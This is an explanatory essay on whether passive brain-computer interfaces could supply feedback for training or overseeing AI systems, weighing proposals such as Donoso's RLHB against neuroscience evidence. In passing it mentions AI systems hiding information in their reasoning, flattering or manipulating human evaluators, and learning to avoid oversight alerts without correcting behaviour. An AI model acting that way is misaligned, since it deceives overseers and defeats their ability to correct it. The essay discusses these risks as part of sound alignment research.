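# Passive brain-computer interfaces and AI alignment: the arguments for and against

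## What passive brain-computer interfaces measure and what AI alignment requires

A passive brain-computer interface (passive BCI) infers a person's mental state from brain activity that occurs naturally while they read, drive or work, without trying to control the interface. Researchers have used passive BCIs to estimate how hard people are concentrating and to detect when they notice a mistake. AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend and value. Some researchers have proposed combining the two. If a computer can detect how a person reacts to an AI system's behaviour, those reactions might help teach the system what people want or alert an overseer when the system does something wrong.

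Whether this could work depends on what a brain recording contains, and on what kind of information alignment is short of.

### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

Every brain-computer interface measures brain activity and turns it into output a machine can use. The types differ in what the user has to do.

With an active interface, the user deliberately changes their brain activity, for instance by imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. This works because imagined movement affects brain activity in much the same way as real movement. In both cases, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second over the brain's movement areas weakens (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-computer interface*). With a reactive interface, the machine presents stimuli and the user attends to one. In the P300 speller, letters flash on a screen, the user watches for the one they want, and the computer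 checks for a small positive voltage that follows a rare, awaited event by about 300 milliseconds.

A passive brain-computer interface (BCI) monitors a person's mental state without requiring them to control it deliberately. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an experiment in a real car in which the driver handled a task that imitated the vehicle's warning and information systems. A computer monitored the driver's brain activity and interrupted the task when mental workload was high, without any action by the driver. The German researcher Thorsten Zander and colleagues introduced the passive category in 2008. In 2011, Zander and Kothe formally described it in *Towards passive brain-computer interfaces* as a combination of BCI technology with the monitoring of mental states.

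"Passive" describes the user's effort, not the hardware, which could be a cap or an implant. *Identifying Thematics in a Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Alharbi, 2023), a review of 92 earlier reviews, gives rates of 20 to 25 bits a minute, or about five letters, for interfaces that rely on the P300 response, and 60 to 100 bits a minute for those that rely on a regularly repeating stimulus such as a flickering light. Such rates may be invaluable to a paralysed patient but would seem slow to anyone with a working keyboard. Slow rates are easier to accept in a passive interface because the user isn't waiting for the output.

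### Ways of recording the brain

Five methods matter here. Most of the figures in millimetres below come from Alharbi and are orders of magnitude at best.

| Method | What it records | Resolution in time | Resolution in space | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | About 10–30 mm | No |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, by infrared light | About ten readings a second, of a response that lags by seconds | About 5 mm | No |
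| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, in a scanner | About one reading every two seconds; the response peaks after 3–6 seconds | About 1 mm | No |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Voltage at the surface | About 3 milliseconds | About 1 mm | Yes |
| Electrodes inside the brain | Impulses of single neurons or small groups | Fine enough for single impulses | Down to one neuron | Yes |

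EEG is spatially coarse because tissue and skull lie between the neurons and the sensor. A scalp electrode picks up the average activity of tens of millions of neurons, according to *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control*. An electrode array on the brain's surface draws on roughly 500,000, and Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implanted recordings at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. But implanting electrodes requires an operation that opens the skull, and if they are inside the brain, scar tissue degrades the signal over time. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a healthy person whose job is to judge chatbot answers.

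The reviews disagree about the spatial resolution of fNIRS. Jain and colleagues rate it "low", the same grade they give EEG, while *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* credits fNIRS with far better localisation. fNIRS tolerates movement, which is part of its appeal, but it reaches only the outer layers of the brain. *Active Rehabilitation Technologies for Post-Stroke Patients* estimates the depth at about 1.5 centimetres.

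For reactions to language, timing probably matters more than location. If words appear on a screen at a little over one a second, the reader has seen several more by the time the blood response to one word peaks, and the responses overlap. Analysts can partly separate them, but EEG avoids the problem and is also cheap and portable. Most of the work that bears on AI feedback therefore uses EEG.

### One reading, from stimulus to output

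*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots (2025)* gives a worked example of each step. The researchers came from Brandenburg University of Technology and Zander Laboratories, a company that Zander co-founded and that has a commercial interest in the method. They asked, among other things, whether a reader's EEG shows that they have just read a false statement.

Participants read short statements, shown one word at a time. Some were true ("The taste of sugar is sweet.") and some false ("A baby cat is called a puppy."), and the last word always determined which. That word stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds while 64 gel electrodes recorded voltage 500 times a second. The design matters because the analysis relies on event-related potentials, which are EEG responses time-locked to an event. The event needs an exact time, and a paragraph of ordinary chatbot prose doesn't provide one.

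Blinks, eye movements and tense muscles also produce voltages at the scalp, often larger than the brain's. The researchers used independent component analysis to separate these from brain signals. This method treats the recordings as mixtures and searches for sources that are statistically independent. A second program labelled each source by its likely origin. The researchers then ran the remaining steps twice, once with all sources and once without the non-brain sources. This precaution is useful because a decoder that works only when muscle signals are included may be detecting frowns, which a camera could do more cheaply.

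The researchers then reduced each recording to a manageable list of numbers, a step called feature extraction. They discarded the first 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, when the signal mostly reflects seeing the word, and divided the next 600 milliseconds into twelve 50-millisecond windows. They averaged the voltage in each window at each of the 64 electrodes, which gave 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per word.

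A decoder, the statistical model that maps brain activity to an estimated mental state, then turned those numbers into one. The researchers chose linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

Here the x's are the voltages, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A score above zero means one class (such as "incorrect") and a score below zero means the other. Finding the weights is called calibration, and it requires examples with known labels. Each participant read 160 statements and pressed a button after each to mark it correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers dropped the trials in which the answer did not match the intended label, about nine per person. They fitted a separate decoder for each person on 80% of the remaining trials (about 120) and tested it on the other 20% (about 30).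 With 768 weights and 120 examples, an unrestricted fit would mostly capture noise, so they used regularisation, which limits how closely the weights can fit quirks of the sample.

The decoder's output is a position between two classes that the researchers picked in advance, so it cannot show whether the reader was bored or amused. The calibration labels came from button presses, so the passive system began with explicit feedback (judgments that people give on purpose), although it is meant to run later on implicit feedback (reactions recorded without asking for a judgment).

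### Chance level and the single trial

An accuracy figure means little without the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally common classes, guessing is right 50% of the time in the long run. If nine statements in ten are true, a decoder that always outputs "true" is 90% accurate without detecting anything. In a small test of, say, 30 trials, guessing can also score well by luck. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* accounts for this by simulating a random classifier and setting the threshold at the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. By that formula, with balanced classes, a decoder has to exceed about 64% accuracy on 30 statements, or about 57% on 120.

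Much of what neuroscientists know about event-related potentials comes from averages over many trials. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) illustrates one person's response to errors with an average of 185 trials. Averaging works because the response recurs on each trial and unrelated activity does not, so averaging N trials reduces the noise by a factor of √N. As a hypothetical example, if false words shifted the voltage by 2 microvolts relative to true ones, and background activity had a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a decoder using that voltage alone would correctly classify about 54% of single words, but about 84% of averages over 100 words of the same kind.

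A system that learns from someone's reactions as they read needs single-trial decoding, which estimates a reaction from one response. It cannot average responses to 100 showings of the same sentence, because the reader's reaction would not be fresh each time. Decoders partly make up for the lack of averaging by combining many electrodes and time windows, and some responses are strong enough to detect without it. Jain and colleagues describe the error-related potential, which follows a mistake that a person makes or observes, as readily detectable in a single trial. Subtler reactions can be missed. Two earlier studies had found average differences between words that clashed with readers' moral views and words that did not, but when Andreessen reanalysed their data in 2023, classifiers for single words did not reach significance.

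### Two tasks within alignment

An AI system can fail because it is incapable or because it does the wrong thing capably. Poole and Lee call the first problem "aptitude" and use "alignment" for whether a system learns to behave as the human intends. Their extreme example of misalignment is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the world into a paperclip factory. The machine pursues its goal capably, but that goal leaves out nearly everything its designers cared about.

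Alignment involves at least two separate tasks. Specification is telling a system what people want, and oversight is people checking what the system does and correcting it. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to clear out an email account has to specify that it can delete old receipts but not letters from a late parent. Somebody also has to notice if the agent starts deleting the letters anyway. Doing one task well does not remove the need for the other, since a system may follow a good specification badly, and even an attentive overseer needs to know what counts as a mistake.

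Oversight and specification also require different information from a brain signal. Neuroscientists distinguish salience, how much something matters to a person, from valence, whether the reaction is favourable or unfavourable. An overseer could make some use of salience alone, because an alert that something important just happened is a reason to look, provided that false alarms are rare. Salience alone is nearly useless for specification, because a developer who knows that an answer mattered to the reader, but not whether the reaction was favourable, cannot tell whether to train for more such answers or fewer.

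### How developers train on human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful and honest an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments instead.

A language model first produces several answers to a prompt. Annotators then rate each answer on a scale or, in a pairwise preference, pick the better of two. Common criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Since people cannot score the enormous number of answers that training requires, developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgments. For pairs, the usual assumption is

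P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores. Equal scores imply an even split between annotators, and a lead of one point implies that 73% would choose A. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

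Direct preference optimisation uses the same pairs and omits the separate reward model. It rests on a mathematical result about the objective just described: once the penalty is fixed, any reward function determines the best language model, and one can run the relation backwards to read a reward off the language model itself. The reward of an answer is then

r(answer) = β × log(p_new / p_old) + c

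where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability under the original model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and c depends only on the prompt. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, c cancels. Developers put this expression into the preference formula and train the language model directly, so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.

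Neither method requires the judgment to come from a mouse click. A decoded reaction could in principle supply a rating or choose between two answers, but the reactions to those answers would have to be comparable. A yes-or-no label such as "noticed an error" does not guarantee that.

### Where ratings fall short, and AI-generated feedback

The case for such an indirect method starts from the defects of ratings. Ratings are expensive because developers must screen and train annotators, then check that they agree with one another and with experts. They also arrive only after the system has finished an answer, and they carry little information. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, and if a 300-word answer contains one wrong date, a low rating does not identify the error. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* lists these limits and adds that too little feedback produces an imperfect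 reward model, which is then inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts. It also equates the resulting wrong outputs with hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. That seems too simple, since a model can also make things up because it lacks the facts. Annotators make mistakes too, and may approve a confident error they cannot check.

Like brain signals, reinforcement learning from AI feedback is a possible remedy. A language model compares the answers in place of the annotator, typically using written criteria. People still choose the criteria and can audit a sample of the model's judgments, but each additional comparison costs only as much as running the model.

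It is difficult to tell how far practice has shifted from human feedback to AI feedback. In October 2025, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* still described human feedback as the main approach to aligning language models, and AI feedback as a newer method that was addressing the problem of scale. Its reference for AI feedback dates from 2023, and it does not count how many labels now come from models, so it supports the claim that the shift is under way but provides little evidence of its size.

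According to the same passage, AI feedback does not solve the lack of density and nuance. This half of the argument is more contestable, and it comes from researchers with a stake in the alternative. A language model can comment on every sentence of an answer, and point out a wrong date, with little more computation than an overall verdict takes. But it cannot record how a particular person reacted to the answer. It can only predict that reaction from criteria and from what other people have written.

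## The proposals and the argument they share

Several researchers and bloggers have proposed recording people's reactions directly and using them to train or oversee AI systems. The proposals range in detail from a paragraph in a blog post to a training objective with an equation. They rely on many of the same assumptions, though most leave some unstated.

### Enhancement, merging and aid to alignment

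Brain-computer interfaces could matter for AI in three ways, according to a division that goes back to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. They could enhance people, for instance with new senses or quicker thinking, so that people keep up with AI systems or solve alignment sooner. They could merge people with AI. Or they could aid alignment by supplying information about people that AI systems or their developers can learn from.

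Elon Musk has presented merging humans with AI as the purpose of his implant company Neuralink. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said a merge is probably the best case for humanity, though in his account it could mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, found no clear explanation of how merging would work and concluded that most versions amount to faster interaction between a person and a machine.

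Aiding alignment is the only proposed use for which the interface would only have to read from the brain. To enhance a mind or join it to a machine, an interface would also have to send information into the brain, whereas a system that learns from someone's reactions can show its answers on an ordinary screen. Enhancement and merging would therefore probably require breakthroughs in implants, while existing EEG caps or scanners might be enough to aid alignment, though nobody has worked out what resolution it would take. niplav also worries that an AI system with write access to the nervous system could hijack its user, a danger that a read-only interface avoids.

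The boundary is untidy in practice. niplav lists several proposals under "merging" that need only reading, and they belong here.

### Imitation, approval and value learning

Many of the early ideas for using brain data to aid alignment came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who suggested them in conversation around 2021. They add this data to techniques that alignment researchers were already studying.

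One such technique is imitative amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of an AI model, and developers train the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The goal is a model that becomes more capable while still reasoning roughly as a person would. But a model can copy someone's sentences without copying the thinking behind them, and it may come to rely on concepts that no human uses. With brain data, developers could train the model to imitate both the sentences and part of the brain activity that accompanied them. Alternatively, the model could receive the recording as an input and imitate only the sentences. Hubinger considers this version trickier to set up. One obvious difficulty is that the model will have no recording when it later works alone.

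Brain data could also add detail to the human judgments used to train AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the more convincing one. In approval-based amplification, a person with AI assistance scores a model's outputs, and developers train the model to score highly. Both methods reduce a judgment to a single number or a yes or no. A brain recording might show that the judge found an argument persuasive and also faintly disgusting, and few people could report on a dozen such scales at once. However, researchers would first have to match the signals to feelings, presumably by calibrating them against what people report. It is an open question whether the result would work better than asking for a score from 1 to 10.

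The most commonly suggested use is value learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do and say. Many sets of values can explain the same behaviour. Someone who orders a salad every day may love salad, or may dislike it and fear a heart attack. Their brain activity when the plate arrives might help to tell these apart. It would only have to make one explanation more likely than the other, so the brain doesn't need to contain a readable list of values.

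All of these ideas assume that a recording adds a useful amount of data. Hubinger asked how much information, excluding noise, a person with an interface would produce in 30 minutes compared with a person at a keyboard. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, lists relevant data rates. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts the maximum for a wide range of other behaviour at 10. The best speech decoding from electrodes inside the brain reaches 13.3 bits a second, compared with 7.0 for decoding text with fMRI, 1.3 for free spelling with EEG and 0.08 for fNIRS. EEG reaches 16.9 when users look at flickering stimuli, but this measures where they are looking, which has little bearing on what they value.

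Most of these figures come from tasks in which people were deliberately trying to communicate, so they are a poor guide to spontaneous reactions. Still, they make it hard to argue for wearable devices on the amount of information alone. The better argument is that the recording supplements what the person types, and even a few extra bits could be worth having if they concern something the person left out.

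### Reactions as live feedback

niplav's most direct proposal makes a human with a brain interface part of an AI system's reward function. The system presents a set of possible outcomes, the interface conveys how desirable the person finds each one, and the system then looks for the actions most likely to bring about the favourites. If the person sends the ratings on purpose, this is ordinary feedback with a faster keyboard. A passive version would decode the ratings from the person's reactions as they read. The person can react only to a description, though, and a paragraph about the future leaves out most of it. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps what people want for its own sake separate from what they want as a means to something else.

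niplav also suggests using interfaces for oversight. A person with one might follow an AI system's reasoning in real time and catch suspicious steps, such as an attempt to hide information in it. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, remained sceptical after collecting the arguments, mainly because the advantage looked like a constant speed-up. Even so, collecting them raised niplav's estimate of the value of such research by a factor of about 1.5.

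Thorsten Zander is much more optimistic. He believes passive interfaces "may offer the most concrete path" to solving alignment, according to the Foresight Institute's podcast episode page, *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*. His case rests on continuous neural feedback, which he contrasts with the ratings developers use now. If a decoder worked while an annotator was reading, it could attach a reaction to each sentence, and a reward model could learn which sentence caused the problem. Zander doesn't claim that the devices read thoughts or an inner monologue.

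His company, Zander Labs, makes a broader pitch in its blog post *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025). It promises to train AI on human experience, but the post describes no training method and reports no results. The examples are a simulator that adjusts its difficulty when a trainee is overloaded, a cockpit system that detects fatigue and a wellness product that responds to stress. Such systems adapt to a person's current state but don't have to learn what that person values, so Zander's claim about alignment would remain unproven even if they all worked well.

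### Reinforcement learning from human brain

The most explicit proposal is in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiment of its own.

Donoso writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time, A(t) for their observable actions, such as writing a sentence or pressing a rating button, and B*(t) for the data that scanners and electrodes capture. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so he treats A(t) as a projection of B(t), one that leaves out much of the brain's activity. RLHF can use only A(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains parts of B(t) missing from A(t), such as the hesitation before someone chooses a word, and that AI systems could learn from them.

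As stated, the hypothesis is almost certainly true, but it doesn't get us very far. Recordings contain plenty that never appears in behaviour, and much of it has nothing to do with values. Alignment needs a stronger claim, that the recording reveals something more about what a person wants to someone who already knows what that person did and said. If V stands for what the person wants, information theory expresses the claim as

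I(V; B* | A) > 0

The left side measures how much B* reduces uncertainty about V for an observer who already has A. If people's ratings contain all the information about V that the recording does, the value is zero and the electrodes aren't worth their cost.

Donoso's method, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), adds recordings to an ordinary RLHF session. Annotators evaluate a model's answers while wearing an EEG cap or lying in an fMRI scanner. Software then extracts a number from activity linked to valuation. Candidate regions include the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. Developers train the model to maximise

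J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α × B_val(x, y) − β × log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, r is the reward model's score, and E is an average over prompts and answers. The last term is the usual drift penalty with strength β, where π_θ and π_ref are the current and original models' probabilities for the answer. The proposal adds B_val, the neural score, with weight α. Setting α to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

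Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.8, and both carry the same penalty. If their neural scores are 0.1 and 0.6 and α is 0.5, the totals before the penalty are 2.05 and 2.10. Training now favours B, although the ratings favour A. This corrects a mistake if the neural score picks up something real that the ratings missed, and introduces one if it doesn't. The equation can't determine which of these is true or how large α should be.

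Annotators can't react to every answer that training produces, so Donoso would train a second model to predict the neural score, much as a reward model predicts ratings. He suggests starting with existing models that predict brain responses to text or images, and collecting new recordings later. All of this happens before release, so users of the finished system need no electrodes.

Adding the neural score to the reward is one of Donoso's options. A confidence signal could give more weight to ratings from annotators who were sure of their answer, and a surprise signal could flag unusual outputs for closer inspection. Eye tracking could link a reaction to the passage that caused it. These uses are more modest, and in some of them the ratings would still determine the reward.

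The equipment Donoso expects annotators to tolerate may not record all the signals he wants. EEG would add little to the cost of a session, but according to his own comparison of methods, it records only from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the ventral striatum lies well below that. fMRI would reach the ventral striatum, but annotators would have to lie still. He hopes software will eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG, which would ease the problem if the predictions were accurate enough.

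### Learning from the brain's processes and rewards

Mineault and colleagues consider uses for brain data beyond scoring answers. One of their proposals extends process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the steps it takes as well as for its final output. People find it tedious to write out their steps, and often can't. A driver who swerves around a child, for example, can't explain how they made the decision. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could replace the missing explanation in such cases, and in moral judgment, complex emotion and long-term planning. They also consider cases where the hidden mental state is itself the target, such as whether someone's motives match their behaviour.

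In one version, a language model would first produce hidden "brain tokens" representing the brain activity of a person working on the same problem, then generate its text based on them. In another, a program that searches through possible moves would learn to consider each option about as often as a human brain does. The evidence for anything this ambitious is thin. Mineault and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fMRI recordings improved speech models, but that fine-tuning language models on recordings of people making moral decisions had no detectable effect. They suspect there was too little data.

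Their other relevant proposal is to infer the brain's own reward functions and give selected ones to AI systems. It builds on the finding that some neurons that release dopamine signal a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the standard form is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the future reward expected beforehand, V(s′) is the future reward expected afterwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Rearranging gives r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′). So if an experimenter measured a prediction error of 2 in an animal that had expected 3 and now expects nothing further, the reward was worth 5 to it. In principle, repeating this across many situations would reveal what the brain treats as rewarding. Developers could then copy the drives behind cooperation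 and leave out aggression and the pursuit of power.

This is harder than the formula suggests, because dopamine signals vary between neurons and an experimenter can't observe V directly. Real rewards also change with the state of the animal. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once an animal has drunk enough. Human rewards change over a lifetime too. Mineault and colleagues expect much of the groundwork to come from flies, mice and songbirds. The proposal is quite different from using passive BCIs, because its aim is to find drives that people share, which doesn't require anyone's reaction to a particular AI output.

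### The 2023 workshop and commercial interests

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a write-up that its authors call preliminary, sorts the ideas into six groups, including enhancement, emulating whole brains on computers, and using brain interfaces to create a reward signal. For the reward signal, participants suggested measuring well-being across much of humanity with cheap devices. They also suggested letting an AI agent test people's reactions to actions it was considering, as in niplav's scheme.

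Participants then ranked the groups. They expected the approaches with the greatest impact to be the least feasible and slowest to develop. Nobody volunteered to rank the costs, so the organisers did it quickly. A ranking made during a two-hour meeting is weak evidence, but it shows how early the field was.

AE Studio, a software company, originally planned to build brain-computer interfaces itself and fund them from its other work, because it didn't trust large technology companies to build them safely. It later turned to a wider range of neglected ideas in alignment research, including reinforcement learning from neural feedback.

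AE Studio and Donoso, like Zander, have a commercial interest in this technology. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne. Mineault and colleagues come mostly from universities, foundations and research organisations, and are more cautious. They want someone to identify a task where brain data beats behavioural data before anyone pays for large-scale recording.

### Six premises

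The case for using brain reactions in alignment comes down to six premises. None of these authors lists them all.

1. When people evaluate something, their brain activity changes in ways that a practical device can read.
2. Developers can use those traces to train or steer an AI system.
3. The traces are evidence of what the person prefers, beyond what the person says.
4. The traces help where an AI system's behaviour is hard to judge.
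5. The traces stay valid when a system optimises for them.
6. The gain exceeds the cost, and cheaper methods would not achieve as much.

People evaluate things with their brains, so liking an answer must differ physically from disliking it. It is doubtful whether a practical device can detect the difference. The best reason to think one could is that EEG already detects error-related potentials in single trials. For finer judgments, Donoso points to fMRI studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of quite different kinds of goods. This suggests that the brain values them on a common scale, although a headset cannot measure this activity.

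Training or steering a system with the traces looks like the easiest step. A learning algorithm accepts any number as a reward, and researchers have used EEG signals to guide robots since 2010. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), EEG readings controlled the refinement of computer-generated images, and people rated the refined images higher than the originals.

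The claim that reactions reveal more than words rests on the limits of self-report. People can't always explain what they want, and sometimes they would rather not. Donoso notes that some valuation happens automatically, without any intention to express a view. If two annotators both rate an answer four out of five, one confidently and the other as a guess, a recording might reveal the difference.

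When behaviour is hard to judge, people sometimes sense a problem before they can say what it is. An experienced programmer may feel uneasy about a piece of code well before finding the bug. A recording of that reaction could mark those lines for a second look, while a rating of the whole program might not capture the unease. This helps only if the programmer reacts to the flaw, though they need not be able to name it.

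Optimisation is a threat because a system trained to raise a measurement may find ways of raising it that are unrelated to its purpose. The best hope is that brain reactions are largely involuntary. An annotator can click through a batch of ratings without reading, but can't so easily fake interest. Donoso suggests making the reward model more robust by training it to predict both ratings and brain responses. An answer that earns a high rating by flattery would then also have to produce the right brain response, which helps only if flattery works less well on the brain response than on the rating. niplav points out that even a system without write access could try to manipulate the person who inspects it.

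Donoso argues that developers already pay annotators to evaluate answers, so they should count only the extra expense of the cap. Mineault and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring brain data to provide information that behaviour can't, or to provide it at a lower price per bit. AI feedback is the obvious alternative, but a commenter on the workshop write-up suggested that a crude signal of disgust or fear from several people might be more trustworthy, and that this would be fairly simple to test. Money could also go to unrelated alignment research, which niplav considers more promising.

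If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The chances are surely not independent, and 80% is an arbitrary figure, but a proposal that can do without some of the premises has a real advantage. All the proposals need a way to use the signal and a gain that justifies the cost. They differ on the other four premises:

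| Proposal | Can a practical device read evaluations? (1) | Do reactions reveal preferences beyond words? (3) | Do they help in hard cases? (4) | Do they survive optimisation? (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating brain data along with language | Needs readable thinking instead | Not needed | Not needed | Less important, as the system copies and does not seek approval |
| Approval signals in debate or amplification | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
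| Value learning | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed once a system pursues the learned values |
| niplav: human in the reward function | Needed | Needed | Needed, as outcomes are hard to foresee | Needed |
| Zander: continuous feedback | Needed, in a wearable device | Needed | Only for answers the reader can't easily judge | Needed |
| Donoso: RLHB | Needed, though a scanner would do | Needed | Only for answers the annotator can't easily judge | Needed |
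| Mineault and colleagues: fine-tuning on brain data | Needs readable mental processes | Needed where behaviour is uninformative | Needed for tasks people can't explain | Less important when the system copies a process |
| Mineault and colleagues: the brain's reward functions | Laboratory equipment would do | Needs shared drives instead | Not needed | Needed |
| Alerts to a human overseer | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed only if the system learns to avoid alerts |

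niplav's scheme and the approval signals need all six premises. Alerts ask for much less, since an overseer can act on salience alone. But if developers then train the system to cause fewer alerts, it could learn to avoid the reaction without correcting the behaviour.

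## What a person's evaluations look like in brain recordings

fMRI provides good evidence for half of the first premise: brain activity changes when people evaluate something. Whether a practical device can read the change depends mostly on EEG, which picks up some reactions to single events but has so far struggled to tell whether a reader agrees with what they are reading.

### Value in the brain scanner

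To find out whether brain activity tracks value, researchers need to know how much a participant values something. Asking is unreliable because people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. Many fMRI studies therefore use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, in which a participant bids for an item and a computer draws a random price. The participant buys the item at the drawn price only if their bid is at least that high. Their best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose a snack is worth $3 to someone. If they bid $2 and the price is $2.50, they miss a purchase they would have liked. If they bid $4 and the price is $3.50, they overpay.

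*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) pooled 24 fMRI studies that used this auction, with 731 participants. It excluded studies that had looked only at regions chosen in advance, then tested where the reported peaks of activity clustered more than expected by chance. The largest cluster was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and 17 of the 24 studies contributed to it. Five studies contributed to a cluster in the left ventral striatum and four to one in the right. In all three clusters, activity rose with the amount a participant was willing to pay.

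This kind of meta-analysis compares coordinates, so it shows where in the brain the studies agree, but not how strong the effect is or how well anyone could guess a bid from one scan.

In a comparison directly relevant to passive interfaces, Newton-Fenner and colleagues looked separately at 16 studies in which participants bid inside the scanner and eight in which they bid outside it. In the second group, the scanner recorded participants when they weren't naming a price. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value in both groups, as one would expect if people value things automatically, without being asked to. However, Newton-Fenner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of studies.

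They also distinguish wanting something from liking it. The auction measures wanting, while the pleasure of having the thing depends on partly different brain circuits. This distinction doesn't settle whether either one amounts to a preference that an AI system should follow.

### Forecasting a crowd from thirty brains

In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a small group of people and use their average brain activity to predict what a much larger group will do. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists studies that have tried this with music, advertisements, microloans, news summaries and videos. In some cases, brain activity predicted the outcome better than the participants' choices did. This is the most striking evidence that brain recordings can contain information about people's evaluations that their answers leave out.

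*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) tested the idea on crowdfunding. The researchers showed 30 people 36 Kickstarter proposals for documentary films. In a scanner, each participant saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then decided whether to fund the film. Participants had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice, so the decisions had consequences. Nobody knew yet which films would reach their funding targets, and 18 eventually did.

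The medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, were more active before participants chose to fund a film. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also predicted which films would succeed on the website. A model based on brain regions classified 59.1% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 52.9% for a model based on the participants' choices and ratings. A second study, with 32 new participants, produced similar figures of 61.1% and 55.8%.

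The margin is less impressive than the title suggests. If each of the 36 films counts once, 59% is about 21 correct answers, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The calculation behind the reported p-value of 0.008 therefore probably counted the same films more than once. The researchers also gave the brain model an advantage by using activity from the moments when it differed between successful and unsuccessful films, where such moments existed. Another model used activity from the whole brain and classified each film after training on the other 35. It classified 24 films correctly (67%), and guessing would do at least that well only about 3% of the time.

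For individual choices, however, ratings were more accurate than brain activity. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each film, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. These ratings identified their own funding decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for brain activity in the selected regions. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding brain activity did not improve accuracy. The ratings had an advantage, since people who have just funded a film may rate it more highly to justify the decision. Even so, the results are discouraging for a developer who wants to use brain recordings to learn what one annotator thinks of one answer.

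Why would brain activity do better for the crowd and so much worse for the individual? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, suggest an answer. They split the value U of an option o to a person i into two parts:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_own(i, o)

Most people share the first part, while the second varies from person to person. Someone might briefly feel interested in a film about beekeeping, as most people would, and then turn it down because they have already backed three films this month. On this account, the nucleus accumbens reflects mainly the early, shared response, while the medial prefrontal cortex brings in personal considerations. In a sample of 30 people, those considerations don't fully average out, so the group's choices are a noisy predictor of everyone else's.

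Genevsky and colleagues took brain data from two earlier experiments, one on crowdfunding for films and one on online videos, and asked new groups of 2,956 and 992 people to choose among the same items online. Models based on the original participants' brain activity explained 25% of the variation in how often the new groups chose each film proposal and 22% for the videos. The original participants' choices explained 10% and 0.5%.

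Part of the difference came from who the participants were. Among the quarter of the online crowdfunding group most similar to the scanned participants in traits such as age and income, the scanned participants' choices explained 19%, nearly as much as the brain model's 21%, and the two together explained 36%. For the videos, a closer match did not help, and choices remained useless. The online groups were also a poor stand-in for the real markets. Their preferences correlated only weakly with the outcomes in the original studies, at 0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos.

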